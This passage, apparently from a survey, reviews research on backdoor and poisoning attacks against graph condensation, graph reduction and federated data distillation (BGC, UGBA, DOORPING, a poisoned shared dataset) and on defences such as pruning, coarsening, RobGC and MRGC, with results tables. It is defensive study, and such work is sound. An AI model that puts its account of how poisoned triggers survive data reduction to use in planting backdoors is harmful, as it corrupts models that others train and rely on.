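Wu and colleagues tested two defences on graphs condensed with GCond and its variant GCond-X. *Prune* deletes the 20% of links that join the least similar nodes in the condensed graph. It never reduced attack success below 65%, and the loss of clean accuracy varied widely. On one Citeseer graph condensed with GCond, attack success fell from 100% to 72% and clean accuracy from 71% to 40%. On one Flickr graph condensed with GCond-X, attack success fell from almost 100% to 70% and clean accuracy by only about 1 point. GCond-X doesn't use links between synthetic nodes,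 so it is unclear what Prune removed there. *Randsmooth* combines votes from several random parts of the graph, and attack success stayed above 81% with it.

BGC assumes that the attacker sees all the data and the condensation process. Wu and colleagues write that an attacker who can't see the process would need a fixed trigger that survives condensation, which they leave for later work.

### The same backdoors on full and reduced graphs

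*On the Robustness of Graph Reduction Against GNN Backdoor* (Zhu, Mandulak and colleagues, 2024) reports the control that the condensation study lacks, but for simpler ways to shrink a graph. *Coarsening* merges nearby nodes, averages their features and gives the merged node their most common label. *Sparsification* deletes links and leaves the features and labels of the remaining nodes unchanged. The attacker is a contributor, who can alter training data but doesn't control the reduction.

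The table shows results for UGBA, an attack designed to evade Prune, with triggers on 5% of the nodes. Each cell gives attack success in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets, averaged over three types of network.

| Dataset | Full graph | Coarsened to half the nodes | Sparsified to half the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 93.4 (85.3) | 49.8 (81.0) | 86.9 (83.0) |
| PubMed | 83.1 (85.7) | 57.3 (85.2) | 66.9 (85.3) |
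| OGB-arxiv | 73.4 (63.8) | 45.8 (61.3) | 75.1 (58.0) |

Graph coarsening, which merges nodes, lowered attack success by 26 to 44 percentage points, with almost no loss of accuracy on PubMed. Merging mixes the trigger's features with those of ordinary nodes, much as averaging can dilute a white-square trigger in distribution matching. Halving the number of nodes in PubMed merged parts of 86% of the triggers.

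Sparsification is more like choosing a subset of real photographs, because any poison that remains is intact. On OGB-arxiv, keeping 70% of the links raised UGBA's success from 73% to 90%. Some other increases that Zhu and colleagues report are less certain. For the GTA attack on the full OGB-arxiv graph, they list 37% success in the coarsening results and 60% in the sparsification results, although both figures should come from the same test.

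The protection also depends on the network, as with images. When coarsening kept 70% of PubMed's nodes, UGBA's success rate fell from 86% to 81% on one common network, GCN, and from 81% to 49% on another, GraphSAGE.

These results support the idea that blending examples weakens a contributor's trigger more than selecting them does. But condensation often shrinks a graph a hundredfold or more and creates new nodes by optimisation. It could therefore remove much more of the trigger, or much less if the optimisation reproduces it.

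The ranking changed for poison meant to lower overall accuracy. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction* (2024) found that sparsification repaired much of the damage from one such attack, Mettack, while coarsening lowered accuracy on poisoned graphs even further.

### Condensing a corrupted graph

*RobGC* (2024) compares condensed and full graphs after random changes to the links. The table gives the accuracy on clean graphs and on graphs where the number of changed links equals the number of original links.

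| Dataset | Full graph, clean → corrupted | Share lost | GCond, clean → corrupted | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.8 → 70.9% | 18% | 80.5 → 64.7% | 20% |
| Citeseer | 77.7 → 69.2% | 11% | 75.5 → 66.2% | 12% |
| PubMed | 88.0 → 77.5% | 12% | 81.4 → 69.8% | 14% |
| OGB-arxiv | 69.9 → 61.2% | 12% | 59.3 → 46.4% | 22% |

Models trained on condensed graphs were less accurate than those trained on full graphs, and they lost a larger share of their accuracy when links were corrupted. In some image tests with random label errors, however, distilled sets lost less accuracy than the full data. The difference may come from the procedure in the graph experiments, which also corrupted the links around the test nodes. Condensing the training graph can't repair those links.

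The RobGC method uses the condensed graph to find and remove doubtful links, then condenses again. On the corrupted Citeseer graph, it raised GCond's accuracy from 66.2% to 72.9%, above the 69.2% from training on the full graph. However, RobGC also cleans the test graph, an advantage the full-graph baseline lacks.

In *Robust Graph Condensation via Classification Complexity Mitigation*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) corrupted graph links, features and labels together. Their method, MRGC, keeps the synthetic classes simple in shape and well separated. On Cora condensed to 2.6% of its size, MRGC reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for GCond, 54.0% for a trajectory-matching method and 49.9% for a distribution-matching one. A method that averages away a rare trigger may therefore still do badly when much of the data is wrong. Neither RobGC nor MRGC has a published backdoor test, so neither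 counts as a defence against BGC.

Some of the resistance to noise may come from using less data. *GC4NC* (2024), a benchmark of condensation methods, found that even a random selection of real nodes reduced the effect of corruption somewhat on Citeseer and Flickr.

### Distilled data in federated learning

In federated learning, each participant, called a client, usually trains on its own data and sends model updates to a central server, which averages them. Distilled sets can replace those updates in two ways.

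In one federated learning setup, each client distils its own data and sends the result to the server, which trains on the combined set. Because clients do their own distilling, a dishonest one could tune a backdoor trigger without interference. Its synthetic images would reach the server unaltered, though mixed with those from other clients.

In the second, the clients distil one set together. Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Federated Data Distillation*, start with random synthetic images on the server. In each round, every client adjusts a copy by gradient matching on its private data, and the server averages the $z$ returned copies:

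$$S_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{z}\sum_{k=1}^{z}S_k.$$

With five clients and ten distilled CIFAR-10 images per class, training on the jointly distilled set gave 43.7% accuracy, compared with 44.3% for ordinary distillation in one place. Averaging over $z$ clients shrinks any one client's change to $1/z$ of its size, but clients return altered images in every round, so a dishonest client can keep pushing the images in the same direction.

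Arazzi and colleagues also ran DOORPING against this joint distillation, letting attackers control just under half of the clients (one of three, or two of five). DOORPING remained effective with three clients but was generally less successful with more, most clearly on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with ten.

Dilution by honest clients can't fully explain the fall, because the attackers' share was no smaller with five clients than with three. The attackers may have interfered with each other. If each one tuned its own square, the server would have averaged several different triggers, and attackers who agreed on one might do better. Each client also has less raw data when more clients share a dataset, and DOORPING sometimes performs badly with little data.

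Arazzi and colleagues conclude that their system resists DOORPING when there are enough clients, but they tested no more than ten. They also didn't test a single attacker among many clients, or the same attack on ordinary federated training with the full data. Still, the decline fits the evidence from images that averaging can weaken poison.

Their main defence is meant to stop a curious server from reconstructing clients' private images. Clients spread part of each label's probability over random other classes. On CIFAR-10 this raised the server's reconstruction error from 0.80 to 1.92 and hardly changed accuracy. They didn't test it against DOORPING, so the averaging was the only protection in the backdoor test.

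A dishonest server has more power than any client because it can send the same poisoned data to everyone. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) describes this risk for a shared public dataset generated by a large generative model. The clients first train on the shared data, which puts the backdoor in all their models. They then compare predictions on the same data and train towards the consensus. Since all the models already output the attacker's answer for triggered examples, each round strengthens the backdoor. The shared data are generated rather than distilled, but a server could distribute a poisoned distilled set in the same way.
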